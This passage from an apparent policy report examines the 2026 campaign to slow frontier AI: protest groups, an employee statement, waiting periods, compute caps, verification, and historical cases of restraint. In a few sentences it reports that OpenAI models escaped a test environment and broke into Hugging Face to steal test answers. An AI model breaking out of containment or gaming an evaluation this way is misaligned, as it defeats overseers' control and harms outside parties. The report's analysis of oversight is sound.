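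The groups disagree about tactics. PauseAI does not allow civil disobedience, and two people who met through it, Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, bonded over wanting to use it. Reichstadter helped found another group, Stop AI, and in September 2025 went on a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's office. The strike got press coverage but no response from the company (Morgan, 2026, *Inside the AI resistance*). On 2 December 2026, 22-year-old Elliot Callender was on the tenth day of his own hunger strike outside the same office (Pho, 2026, *From hunger strikes to human barricades*). PauseAI's global and American organisations have also split acrimoniously.

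Stop the AI Race, a smaller group in San Francisco, makes the most carefully designed demand. It asks the head of every major AI company to promise to pause if all the others credibly do the same. A company can make this promise without falling behind, but the promise has no effect until the most reluctant company also makes it. Sloan joined the group's July march and wrote in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that he would have stayed away from a general protest against AI.

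### What the 1,200 employees asked for

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and reached the internet. They had then broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. A week later, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier".

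They warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, after which progress could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control it. They wrote that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow everyone together. They asked the US government to support work with other countries on the technology and rules needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". These would have to include ways to verify that a rival has slowed down.

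The signatories did not ask any company to slow down at that time. They named no speed limit, date or event that should trigger a slowdown, and did not mention extinction. "They don't want a pause," Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said of those he had talked to (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

On the first day 1,134 people signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). In an early count, 546 signatures came from Anthropic, about 10% of its staff, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request.

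The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks so many people signed the statement because they could do so whether or not they wanted a slowdown soon. One signatory, Micah Carroll of OpenAI, wrote that the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another, also from OpenAI, promised to fight any permanent pause. Nate Soares, who runs the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, found the wording far too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of disaster, somebody would close it at once, and nobody would begin by praising the commutes it might allow.

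Soares is right that the signatories had agreed on very little, but preparing to slow down is useful under any of their views. A request for an immediate pause would probably have lost many of the senior signatories who made the statement newsworthy. In September, Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk went further and agreed that companies should pace frontier AI development, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. This tested Grace's guess about persuading a few leaders. Some employees soon began organising across companies to hold the four men to their word. They had some reason to doubt it, because on 29 September Anthropic's head of public policy published an article called "You can't do safety from second place", which Shapira lists in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*.

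### Catching up after a pause

The safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to slowing AI partly because of overhang, the unused capacity that builds up during a pause. Suppose the largest training run would normally grow fourfold each year. If companies stop training for a year but keep buying chips, their first run afterwards can be four times as large as their last. They then make a year's progress in one step, without anyone having studied the stages in between. If they also stop buying chips, they resume roughly where they left off.

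Slowing down instead of stopping would still allow a sudden jump when the limit is lifted. Suppose rules let the largest training run only double each year for two years, while the available computing power grows fourfold each year. At the end, companies would be allowed a run 4 times the original size but could carry out one 16 times that original size, the same fourfold gap as after the one-year stop. Regulators could prevent the jump by raising the limit gradually, much as the American government relaxed its rules on gene splicing in stages.

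Nobody has tested this, because there has never been an industry-wide pause. The history of GPT-4 gives the objection some support. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power to train such a model existed about two years before OpenAI used it, so unused capacity can build up and a developer can then draw on it quickly. But investors would probably buy fewer chips if nobody could use them to train better models, which would shrink the overhang. Altman said the July break-in forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, but one company's pause can't show what would happen if all of them stopped.

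### Less careful rivals

Shah's other objection was that a slowdown would mostly restrain the developers who worry about safety. Anthropic's experience in 2022, when it held back its chatbot and OpenAI released ChatGPT, supports him. So does the absence of Musk's AI company from the July signatories, which thezvi found conspicuous.

Grace built a simple model in which the careful developer should slow down even if its rival doesn't. The two developers are equally likely to win if neither puts any effort into safety. An unsafe AI has a 7% chance of destroying humanity and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. If the careful developer puts all its effort into safety, it is certain to lose, but its safety work makes the rival's system half as safe as it could be.

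If "half-safe" simply means an even chance of being safe, the total risk of a bad outcome falls from 14% to about 9.5%, even with a 5% chance that the rival wastes a safe system's potential. If only a tenth of the safety work reaches the rival, the risk is still about 13%. The case for slowing down unilaterally therefore depends on whether rivals use published safety research, and a reckless rival may not.

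Moving the work elsewhere would also be hard. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* says that only a few thousand experts could pursue superintelligence, and they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines from a handful of factories. In 1977 a Cambridge councillor could warn that biologists would splice genes in their basements, but nobody can train a leading AI model that way. These constraints will weaken if training gets cheaper, and they don't apply to models that companies have already released for anyone to copy. Axios reports that the Chinese ones are catching up.

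Predictions of what China would do are mostly guesswork. At a Senate hearing on rogue AI that autumn, one senator thought such a tightly controlled society would stop before it lost control of its AI, while another said China was not concerned with human life. China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI in July 2025, but it has not agreed to slow down. Grace noted that if fear of China is all that prevents an American slowdown, China is in an excellent position to propose a joint one.

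### Benefits that would come later

A delay would also postpone whatever good advanced AI might do. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to 6 million deaths that AI would have prevented. But if each year of delay also reduced the chance of AI killing all 8 billion people by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save 8 million lives on average. The share of deaths prevented and the reduction in risk are invented figures.

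A year's delay can therefore be worth very large losses to anyone who thinks that the danger is large and that a year of safety research would noticeably reduce it, but not to someone who thinks the year would make no difference to safety. Nobody has a good measure of how much a year improves safety, and the amount probably varies. A commenter quoted by thezvi thought that pausing for a year at the time of GPT-2, in 2019, would have achieved nothing. He had changed his mind about slowing down after seeing how much AI agents sped up the best safety researchers he knew.

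Grace hoped to preserve some of AI's benefits during a slowdown by letting companies keep applying existing methods, for example to medicine. The October 2025 statement would allow that. This may not satisfy everybody, because a ban made in the name of safety can last for decades while people die, as in her own example of the strep A vaccine.

### The predicted backlash

Byrnes had predicted that a campaign for regulation would turn AI researchers against the people working on safety. The July statement is strong evidence against this, because researchers at the leading companies joined the request and their employers supported it.

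Leading the Future, a political fund set up to discourage AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million, some of it from an OpenAI co-founder. That is over 160 times PauseAI's three-year budget. But in the third quarter of 2026, just before the congressional elections, the fund reported no new donations, while funds that favour AI safety had become a major source of campaign money (Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

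Leicht, in *The Flood*, warns that newly rich AI company employees could give too much money to a few safety organisations and provoke opponents. Critics have already accused one campaign, Irreplaceable, of pretending to be a grassroots movement. It offered organisers $2,000 a week but named no donors, according to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*. Other groups have too little money, and Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, considers grassroots work perhaps the most underfunded part of the field.

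Violence is a more serious risk to the campaign's reputation. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's online forum, and the group condemned the attack unequivocally (Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*). Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's global organisation, thinks even peaceful disruption is "extremely counterproductive", because it lets companies portray their critics as criminals. So far there is no sign that the attack reduced support. PauseAI gained volunteers faster in the following months, though it might have gained more without the attack.

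### What changed people's minds

The companies seem to have responded first to the abilities of the newest systems. On 4 June 2026, almost seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow the development of new models (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026)). It disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its code. The July statement, which OpenAI helped to word, appeared only a week after the break-in was disclosed, so the organisers had probably started earlier.

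The incident made the idea more urgent. Before it, thezvi thought it was too early to make every company slow down, but he already wanted companies to move resources into safety work. He also wanted rules requiring any company to pause its most advanced training if it could not meet safety and testing requirements. Afterwards he thought OpenAI in particular might have to stop and fix its models.

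PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups give a rough measure of the effect on the public. According to Guardian figures reprinted in Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, weekly sign-ups doubled to about 100 after the Hugging Face incident and reached 681 in the September week when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and warned that superintelligent AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

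| Period in 2026 | New PauseAI volunteers a week |
|---|---|
| Before the Hugging Face incident | About 50 |
| After the incident | About 100 |
| The week of Coxon's warning | 681 |

A single employee's resignation thus seems to have brought in far more people than a real break-in by AI. The comparison is not quite fair, because Coxon's warning followed a summer of alarming news. Company leaders also warned about superintelligence around the same time, and PauseAI was holding protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week. The Berlin protest was one of the first of its kind in Germany, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026). Sign-ups also measure the enthusiasm of a few hundred people and are weak evidence of what everyone else thinks.

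These causes are also hard to separate because they were connected. OpenAI's models could break into Hugging Face only because they had become very good at hacking, and people understood the break-in partly through ideas that campaigners had spread for years. A book by Yudkowsky and Soares had persuaded Greg Casar, a member of Congress, before the break-in. After Coxon resigned, Soares went to Washington for a meeting with one representative, and at least six came in to ask questions (thezvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*).

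Without the campaigners, the models would still have escaped and the public would still have been alarmed, but politicians might have treated the break-in as an ordinary security failure and asked for better firewalls. The campaigners' main contribution was probably to have an explanation ready when people wanted one, as opponents of GM food did during the scare over British beef. Protest marches of a few hundred people are much less likely to have changed the minds of company leaders, several of whom had worried about AI since before PauseAI was founded.

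### Why so many agree and so few march

Americans were already open to slowing AI in April 2023, when 69% of respondents in a YouGov poll supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Pew found in 2025 that 50% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup survey the same year, 80% wanted rules for AI safety even if these slowed development. A poll for the Future of Life Institute that autumn found that 64% thought superhuman AI should either never be built or not be built until it was proven safe.

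By autumn 2026, nearly 80% of Americans in one national poll favoured slowing or stopping AI development. The pollster David Shor found that 64% of voters thought AI could threaten humanity's survival and that large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action, even after hearing about the risk from China. Support for slowing AI seems to have risen only moderately since 2023, though the poll questions differ too much for an exact comparison.

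How much people cared changed more. Shor reported that AI had gained as much importance to voters in one week as in the previous year. Even so, it ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. Someone who puts 21 other issues first will tell a pollster that AI should slow down but won't spend a Saturday campaigning for it.

Da Rui and Fournes report that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI at one of its conferences in Brussels but asked for more public support. A legislator who acts alone annoys an industry that her government is courting and gains few votes. Da Rui and Fournes were asking readers for money to organise such support, but the low ranking in Shor's poll fits their account.

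Protests also have a coordination problem. A march of 100,000 people might impress a government, but one more person at a march of 300 makes no visible difference, so each worried person has little reason to go first. To try to solve this, Soares's institute is collecting pledges for a march on Washington, which it will hold only if 100,000 people sign up. Many people also stay home because they believe nothing can stop AI, and their absence makes it harder to stop.

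The people who do turn up often want different things. Unions, religious organisations and PauseAI all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). At Pull the Plug's march in London on 5 December, hundreds of protesters asked for regulation led by ordinary people, and some had come from Manchester, Devon and Cardiff to oppose data centres (Anews' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026)). Such alliances bring in more people, but they also make it easier for a government to offer something other than a slowdown, such as protection for jobs or cleaner power for data centres.

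Opposition to a nearby data centre attracts supporters more easily than warnings of a distant catastrophe. The supporter list of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a century-old charity that took up the issue of data centres, grew from 400 to 4,000.

### What governments had done by December 2026

No American law required companies to slow the development of AI. PauseAI takes some credit for the defeat of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025, after its volunteers and others urged senators to drop the ban from a budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, a margin so large that the ban would almost certainly have failed without PauseAI.

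California, New York and Illinois are among the states that have passed laws on the most advanced AI. On 3 September 2026 the legislators behind the strongest of these laws called that summer's incidents a "warning shot" (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). The state laws mostly make companies publish safety plans or submit to audits, and do not limit how fast they may develop AI. A federal draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would have added stronger audits without forcing companies to follow the auditors' advice, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. It would also have overridden many state laws.

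Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three more ambitious proposals that were before Congress by early December. All three would let the government block dangerous models. One, the SAFE AI Act, would also let it limit how quickly AI's capabilities grow, which is close to what the July signatories wanted to make possible. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months. President Trump had said in the autumn that he wanted AI companies to police themselves.

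The same administration had already delayed AI more directly than any campaigner. In the summer of 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks, and it made OpenAI postpone the full release of another. Officials were worried about what the models could do, but they delayed only releases, not training, so the companies could keep developing more capable systems. Still, the episode shows that a government hostile to regulation can act within weeks when it sees a threat to security.

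In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for urgent regulation after a cyberattack that used AI hit the Department for Work and Pensions. ETV Bharat mentions the attack together with the November march of 1,000 people, but the attack was reason enough for him to raise the subject.

Opponents of data centres won more than anyone else. On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures in ten states, by CNBC's count, and sided against data centres in nearly all of them. They objected mostly to electricity bills, water use and pollution, and few were trying to prevent superintelligence. A company that loses a vote in one town can build in another, so these votes will slow AI only if enough places refuse or the delays make computing power much more expensive. A national moratorium on data centres would be harder to avoid. Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* in July that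 the idea was going mainstream among House Democrats, but Congress had not passed one.

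## How much time the 2026 pacing proposals would buy

By the end of November 2026, four months after the employees' statement, company leaders and outside forecasters had proposed several specific limits on how fast the most advanced AI systems improve. Slowing development this way, without stopping it, is called pacing. Forecasters expect the limits Anthropic has adopted to delay advanced AI by a few days to a few weeks, and the law Anthropic's chief executive wants to delay it by months. They expect a delay of about a year from a cap on computing power, which no company has accepted.

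### What Anthropic did and what it asked for

Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but put this off until January, a delay of six weeks or more. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Dario Amodei said that no safety incident prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if its safety work was not good enough by January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and was moving over 100 more.

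The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Staff may still use the model for safety and security work during that time. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen the wait.

Amodei wants Congress to impose a much longer wait on every leading developer for models with "significantly greater capabilities" than earlier ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor, which builds the next one, without people taking part or understanding what is happening.

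AI already does some of this work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated in November that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. The uncertainty is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (Zvi Mowshowitz is the blogger who posts as thezvi.)

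### Thresholds

A waiting period limits what a company may do with a finished model, while a threshold is a level of capability that a company may not pass until it has met some safety standard. Amodei's proposed law includes both. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in September that he hoped for voluntary slowdowns, and he has since suggested a way to measure where a threshold lies.

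Pachocki offered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text after pretraining, as a basis for shared safety standards and future pacing. If a model typically gives the right next word a one-in-eight chance, its perplexity is 8. Improving to one in four lowers it to 4. OpenAI published its own figures, although they show competitors where it stands, and Sam Altman hoped the field could agree on common limits. Nobody can say how much delay a limit would cause until the field agrees on one.

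Perplexity also misses much of the progress in AI models. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, by OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.2 differed little in perplexity from GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Most of the company's progress in those years came from training after the pretraining stage, and a limit based on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Companies also divide text into units differently, which makes their scores hard to compare.

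In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, suggest that the government first define the point at which automated AI research becomes severely risky. Past that point, the government would encourage companies to shift resources from the riskiest research to safety or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. The researchers are unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm, so for now they recommend only preparing for it.

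### Caps on computing power

The AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, would make that shift compulsory without waiting for a threshold. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), by group members Larsen and Dean, proposes capping the share of a company's computing power used to make AI more capable, and illustrates the cap with a hypothetical company.

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
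|---|---|---|
| Making AI more capable | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company would keep all its chips and could use far more of them to serve paying customers, so it might even earn more at first. It would fall behind only in developing the next model. Such a cap would also do little to reduce the overhang described earlier, because the company would still have the chips when the cap ended.

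Larsen and Dean count any work that makes AI more capable towards the cap, even if it also makes AI safer, so Paul Christiano's early work on RLHF would have counted towards OpenAI's cap. The rule is blunt, but a looser one would let a company relabel much of its ordinary research as safety.

### Why a 60-day wait costs less than 60 days

During a waiting period, researchers keep working with the previous model, which is usually only a little worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model lets a company do research 3 times as fast as it could without AI, and the old model 2.7 times as fast.

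In 60 days, researchers would do 180 days' worth of unaided work with the new model and 162 with the old one. A 60-day wait would therefore leave them 18 days of unaided work behind. That work would take them 6 days to do with the new model, so the wait delays progress by 6 days. In general, the delay is the length of the wait multiplied by the share of research speed that the company gives up, here 60 × 10%.

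The delays add up, because a model that arrives 6 days late delays its successor too, and the successor then has its own wait. If every model is a ninth faster than the last, the total delay is 30 days after five generations and 60 after ten.

A waiting period also slows development more when models arrive more often. With a 60-day wait, a company that produces a new model every 120 days works at 90% of its possible speed half the time and loses 5% of its progress. If a new model comes every 60 days, the company always works at 90% and loses 10%. If one comes every 30 days, it is always two generations behind, works at 81%, and loses 19%. A waiting period therefore slows development very little now but would slow it more if AI began to improve itself quickly. That is roughly what Amodei wants from a waiting period, which he compares to a control rod in a reactor.

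The size of each improvement also matters. If the old model sped research up only 1.5 times, the 60-day wait would delay research by 30 days. If AI hardly helped with research, the wait would cause almost no delay, but there would be little self-improvement to slow down.

### The AI Futures Project's estimates

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's computer model to estimate the delay to two milestones. The earlier is an AI that matches the best human researchers at AI research, which would fully automate that research. The later is an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. The first two delay columns below show Lifland's medians.

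| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Lifland assumes that the 60-to-90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, and calls this assumption generous. Amodei's wording covers only significantly more capable models, so a company might avoid the wait by making many small improvements. Lifland also warns that the medians come from wide ranges of possible outcomes.

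The 126 days and Lifland's 2 months are delays to different milestones. Between automated research and superintelligence, a company has to go through more waits, at a time when models are improving fastest. Lifland's closest comparable estimate is for white-collar work. If the low end of that range corresponds to the 60-day wait, the delay is about 106 days, and 20 more days for a harder milestone is a small difference. With a 14-day wait, the estimates also rise, from about 28 days to 37. But the two analyses do little to confirm each other, because they share a model and any mistake in it would affect both.

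Lifland's median estimate is that delaying pretraining gains only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic postponed one large training run but did not stop its research, so its staff can keep improving their methods and use what they find in the run that starts in January. Amodei called the six-week postponement substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic may therefore have lost more time against its competitors than it gained for everyone else.

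The largest estimate is for the cap, with Larsen and Dean expecting a 15% limit starting in January 2027 to delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid self-improvement, by roughly a year. They published quickly and are not very confident in the details. In the later *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as about as good as waits or slightly better, and would ideally use both. A cap would slow research immediately, while a wait would have more effect later.

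In September Amodei had written that "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A delay of 126 days is about a third of a year. If the delay kept growing with the length of the wait as it does between Gould and Bostock's two estimates, gaining a year would take a wait of about six months. The AI Futures Project had suggested a longer wait in August. One idea in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *How to pace the US frontier*, was to allow AI research only with the help of models trained at least nine months earlier.

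These estimates leave out two benefits of waiting. Under Anthropic's 14-day rule, safety researchers can use a new model from the first day, so for two weeks they have better tools than their colleagues in capability research. This is differential technological development on a small scale. The wait also gives people time to examine a model before researchers use it to help build the next one, and two months of testing could be worthwhile even if the next model arrived only a week late.

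### Amodei's case for slowing down without stopping

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger from AI depends on how companies build it, and that the right choices can make the danger very small. He considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not build AI safely.

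Amodei also expects a careful company to influence the others. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the field.

The AI Futures Project supports his waiting period but thinks that making AI safe will take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland sees no way to get enough time without an agreement between the two countries. The group would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

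Its plan for such an agreement, *AI 2040: Plan A*, includes a pause of a couple of years. Semafor's *View* compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. Amodei also wants coordination with China, as the last of three steps, but Lifland notes that the new essay rarely mentions it.

Much of this dispute depends on how long the safety work will take. Four months is a large share of the time needed if the work takes one year, but almost nothing if it takes ten. Neither side can show that its guess is right. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei never explains why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or how it would find out in time if it could not. He would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be good if every country joined it, which would show how much of the objection to a pause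 is about China.

### How much delay the American lead allows

Chinese companies are about six or seven months behind US companies, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would fit within that gap even if Chinese companies carried on at full speed, but a delay of a year would not.

Chinese companies might not carry on at full speed, however. They save time by training on the output of American models and by copying methods American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind. If American models improve more slowly, there is less to copy, so the United States would probably lose only part of its lead by limiting research. Parrack (2026) adds in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much computing power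 for AI, which would let it run more research and use more AI after a slowdown.

This is a reasonable answer to the fear that any American slowdown would give China the lead, but it would not reassure someone who thinks safety work will take a decade. It also depends on export controls continuing to keep advanced chips out of China.

### Acting alone

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop whether or not anyone else does. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that six more generations of models lead to an AI that nobody can control, and that no progress happens during the waits. Even then, the 14-day rule would delay that AI by only 84 days. Gould and Bostock's estimate, which accounts for research that continues during the waits, is less than half of that. Häggström objects most to Amodei asking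 for a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days while imposing only 14 on his own company.

The replaceability argument implies that one company's longer wait would gain little time if its rivals were close behind. The wait could still show that such a rule is workable, as Amodei hopes the shorter one will. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes the pressure against waiting longer. After finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks, and the pause gave time for tests. Outside testers then said they could not tell whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway.

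### Whether anyone outside can check

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the simpler complaint that nobody outside Anthropic ever saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. Anthropic also decides which research is exempt from the 14-day rule as safety work. Investors already knew about the delay by 30 November, because the company had disclosed it on 26 October in the filing for its share sale, which listed it among the risks to the business.

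The filing makes it harder to believe that the company invented the delay, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk, as Tech Trenches accepts. But it does not help anyone check the 14-day rule. The outside evaluators Anthropic has begun to admit might be able to check it, if they can see which models its researchers use. Amodei promised them roughly the access an employee has, but Mowshowitz writes that they are not getting all of it, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

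A waiting period could be easier to verify than Anthropic's version. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company send an auditor a hash of each new model, a short code calculated from the model's exact contents that identifies the model without revealing it. The company could then use that model only for safety testing until a set number of days after the auditor received the hash. The wait would be 10 days at first and might rise to 90. A company could not avoid the wait by improving a model in small steps, because the rule would compare each version with the last model to complete its wait. The auditor would still need some way to detect a company that used a model early or never sent its hash.

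A cap on computing power needs more elaborate checks. Companies would have to log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an independent auditor to verify. In a longer version of their proposal, Dean and Larsen say that basic logging would not be enough if a company were determined to cheat, because it might rent chips elsewhere or mislabel its research. They think stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%. No such system was in place when Anthropic announced its commitments, so in January its own executives will decide whether the security work is good enough for pretraining to begin.

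## What comparisons across many technologies show

Five technologies are too few to support a general rule, and a different five might lead to a different conclusion. Several people worried about AI have therefore gathered larger collections. Matthijs Maas, who studied AI governance at the University of Cambridge, compiled a long list. AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace co-founded, investigated three technologies in more depth. Charlie Harrison quantified the effect of protest in six cases.

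### Maas's list of technologies held back

Maas counted about 160 candidate cases in the list. He looked for technologies that people delayed, chose not to build, or abandoned after building, whether one government or company decided alone, several agreed, or somebody imposed the decision from outside. He gave the cases subjective ratings for how strong the restraint was and how well it might carry over to advanced AI. He called the list preliminary and said many cases needed much more work.

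In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Maas gives six explanations for long delays.

| Explanation | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody noticed an easy invention | The flying shuttle, which weavers got in 1733 after five thousand years of weaving |
| Inventors and investors were unsure of the law | Mechanised sawmills in England, which people wrongly believed Parliament had banned |
| Local taste | Electric cars in the 1900s, which seemed less masculine than petrol cars |
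| Orders from the government | Japan's 250-year ban on firearms |
| Infighting among officials | India's nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union's early long-range missiles |
| Earlier choices drew money elsewhere | Neural networks, because early funding and hardware favoured a rival approach to AI |

Dissenters are almost absent from this table. Weavers opposed the flying shuttle only after its invention, so their opposition cannot explain why it took so long to invent. A mistake about the law held back the sawmills. Some of the explanations are also doubtful. Early electric cars, for example, had heavy batteries that stored little energy, which would have hurt their sales whatever men thought of them.

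Maas's examples of abandoned projects are mostly military. Governments gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. The United States never built Edward Teller's design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and it gave up nuclear-powered aircraft because of their cost and risk. Maas attributes many such decisions to cost, doubts about whether the technology would work, or political quarrels. He attributes only a few to genuine concern about risk, treaties, international standing or public pressure.

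The list is good evidence against the view that states always build whatever looks strategically useful. It is weaker evidence against the position of Barnett and colleagues, the determinists at Mechanize, who say that people can forgo a technology if they have a substitute. For example, a country without Teller's giant bomb still had thousands of smaller ones.

Maas found that restraint by a single country was easier when development took a long time and produced nothing profitable along the way, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the technology. AI companies already sell their products, and several of them compete. Maas doesn't claim that AI will be easy to restrain.

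### Who stopped what, according to AI Impacts

AI Impacts asked why people had not pursued three technologies that seemed very valuable. Two of them are geoengineering, which here mainly means proposals to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles high into the atmosphere, and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger wrote the case studies, and the organization's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from them. The estimates below come from its *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

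| Technology | Who held it back | Estimated value forgone |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Climate scientists and environmental groups, who prevented experiments | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Governments, under pressure from local opponents who grew into national movements | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Challenge trials for covid vaccines | Ethics boards and the norms of medical research | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives |

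These are guesses to the nearest power of ten. AI Impacts elsewhere puts the cost of restricting nuclear power in some countries at tens of billions of dollars a year.

The geoengineering case best supports the idea that a few scientists can steer a technology at an early stage. Researchers treated the subject as taboo until 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. Within two years, the number of papers on it had risen more than twentyfold. A norm that depends on a few respected people can therefore collapse quickly when one of them changes sides. Scientists who want nobody to make mirror life face the same risk.

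Ethics boards and safety regulators hold technologies back for a different reason. The public blames them when they approve something harmful but rarely notices when they refuse something useful. AI Impacts thinks this gives them a strong incentive to refuse, even when delay costs billions of dollars.

It also gives a good reason to doubt its own findings. The figures in the table measure what society lost, and the companies and officials who held back may have given up much less. For example, society would have gained a great deal from an earlier covid vaccine, but Pfizer might have earned little more by selling the same doses two months sooner. AI developers expect to keep a large share of the money their systems earn, so restraint would probably be harder for them than these cases suggest.

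### How much difference protest made

Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, defines the influence of protest as the probability of an outcome with the protests minus its probability without them, in percentage points. He counts public advocacy, such as open letters, as protest.

| Outcome | Effect of protest (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Britain's stricter climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
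| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt on approving GM crops | 30–50 |
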